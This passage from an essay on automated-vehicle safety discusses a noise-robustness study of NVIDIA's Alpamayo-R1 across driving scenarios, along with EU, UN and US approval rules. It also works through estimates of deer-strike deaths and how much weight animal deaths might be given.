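Published results differ widely between scenarios. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, for example, is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than overall. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured such differences directly in a driving model.

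One study tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, disturbing each clip's camera images in eight ways to produce 15,968 disturbed clips. Four of the disturbances added random noise at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70, two changed the brightness and two added fog. The study defined the noise limit as the highest strength at which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. For all clips together, the limit was 50.

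The last column of the table shows how often the path also changed drastically when a disturbance changed the model's written explanation. A change counts as drastic if it falls into the worst two of six bands.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit | Share of drastic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right within the lane | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
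| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

The overall limit was too strict for four of the six scenarios with enough clips to judge. It was too loose only for moving right, as when edging past a parked vehicle, and seven clips are too few to establish that. Even so, an average can miss a problem this rare. The seven clips are 0.35% of the total, so if the model's error on them doubled, the overall error would rise by only about 0.35%, far below the 15% allowance.

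The differences in noise limits are uncertain, since the 95% interval for every scenario includes 50, but the differences in severity are clearer. The model tolerated more noise in stop-signal scenarios than in lane keeping, but when its explanation changed, a drastic change of path was four times as likely in the stop-signal scenarios. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights stand out well even in a noisy image, but that mistaking "stop" for "go" changes the whole path. They therefore propose two limits for each scenario, one for when the model starts to fail and one for how badly it fails.

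Both researchers work for NVIDIA, and they tested one model on one dataset. They measured changes in planned paths, not crashes, and had no separate category for animals. If contrast matters as much as they suggest, a grey deer at dusk could be one of the first things to disappear in a noisy image.

### Approval rules in late 2026

The European Union's rule for approving fully automated vehicles combines both approaches. In its original wording, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to a positive risk balance. The regulation suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 30 mph, the deaths of people lying in the road in the worked example would equal only 6%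 of that limit.

Other parts of the regulation set requirements for individual scenarios. An automated vehicle must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The list doesn't include a person lying in the road, but manufacturers must add scenarios for other critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable. A fallen rider is surely one of these, so an authority would have grounds to refuse the controller despite its good total.

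*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found it unclear how anyone could address concerns beyond net accident statistics in practice under this rule. The Commission amended the rule in March 2026. As reproduced by Europalov, the recitals refer to adapting several definitions, partly to align with the United Nations framework.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its own rules on June 24, 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions, a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as EU members and Japan, and a non-binding template for others, including the United States and China. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted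 for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the roughly six months that binding UN vehicle regulations normally take to come into effect.

Under the UN rules, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver, and a careful driver would usually stop for a fallen rider. However, a proposed text for the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better. One manufacturer could therefore compare crash rates while another compares responses scenario by scenario. Consumer Reports objects that comparison with a careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

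As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls once they are on the road. The legal test is again "unreasonable risk", and in practice NHTSA has looked at individual scenarios. Waymo's good overall record didn't prevent recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones. In July 2026, NHTSA also warned developers about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case.

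NHTSA is working on performance tests and standards of behaviour, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*. The effort follows incidents in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency responders. Tests based on such incidents would catch known failures, but they might not include a fallen rider until a vehicle had hit one.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would have required safety cases for automated vehicles generally. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that a House committee left the bill out of its transport package, though the package does require safety cases for autonomous trucks.

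### Where a deer strike falls

A controller that hit every deer would cause more deaths in total than American drivers do, because deer are much more common than people lying in the road. Suppose each driver covers 12,000 miles a year and meets two deer, or one every 6,000 miles. Over 100 billion miles, the controller would hit about 17 million deer. Going by insurance claims, about one deer strike in 6,000 kills a person, so roughly 2,800 people would die. With American drivers, crashes of all kinds kill about 1,200 people over that distance.

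A narrower fault could go unnoticed. Suppose the controller misses only deer whose legs are hidden by grass, which is one deer in 1,000, and otherwise does as well as human drivers. About three more people would die, raising total road deaths by 0.2%, but deer strikes would rise by about 40%, from 40,000 to 57,000.

Most safety rules would give low priority to a fault that makes a car mishandle deer. ISO 26262 measures severity by injuries to people, and most deer strikes only damage the car. Even if engineers rated a strike S1, for light or moderate injuries, an exposure of E2 and a controllability of C3 would bring the sum to only 6, which requires only ordinary quality management. The EU rule lists animals standing in the lane, moving into it or waiting on the shoulder among the things a vehicle may meet, but its table of example responses has no entry for them. It also requires vehicles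 to give the highest priority to human life, which rules out swerving into oncoming traffic to save a deer.

None of this counts the deaths of the deer. Koopman's definition of a loss includes the injury or death of animals but doesn't specify how much weight they should have. If a deer's death counted for one ten-thousandth as much as a human death, and every strike killed the deer, the 17,000 extra strikes would add the equivalent of 1.7 human deaths to the three human deaths already counted.

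Giving the deer that weight would also lower the braking threshold by more than a third, because it would raise the harm of a typical strike by about 60%, counting deaths alone. The vehicle would then brake hard for more shadows, at some risk to the people behind.

Comparing the controller with a careful driver also helps here, because the comparison doesn't depend on how badly anyone is hurt. On a clear road, a careful driver would stop for a deer standing in the lane 100 metres ahead, so a controller that always hit it would be worse than that driver even if its passengers were never injured. If the deer jumped out 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, a careful driver would probably hit it too.
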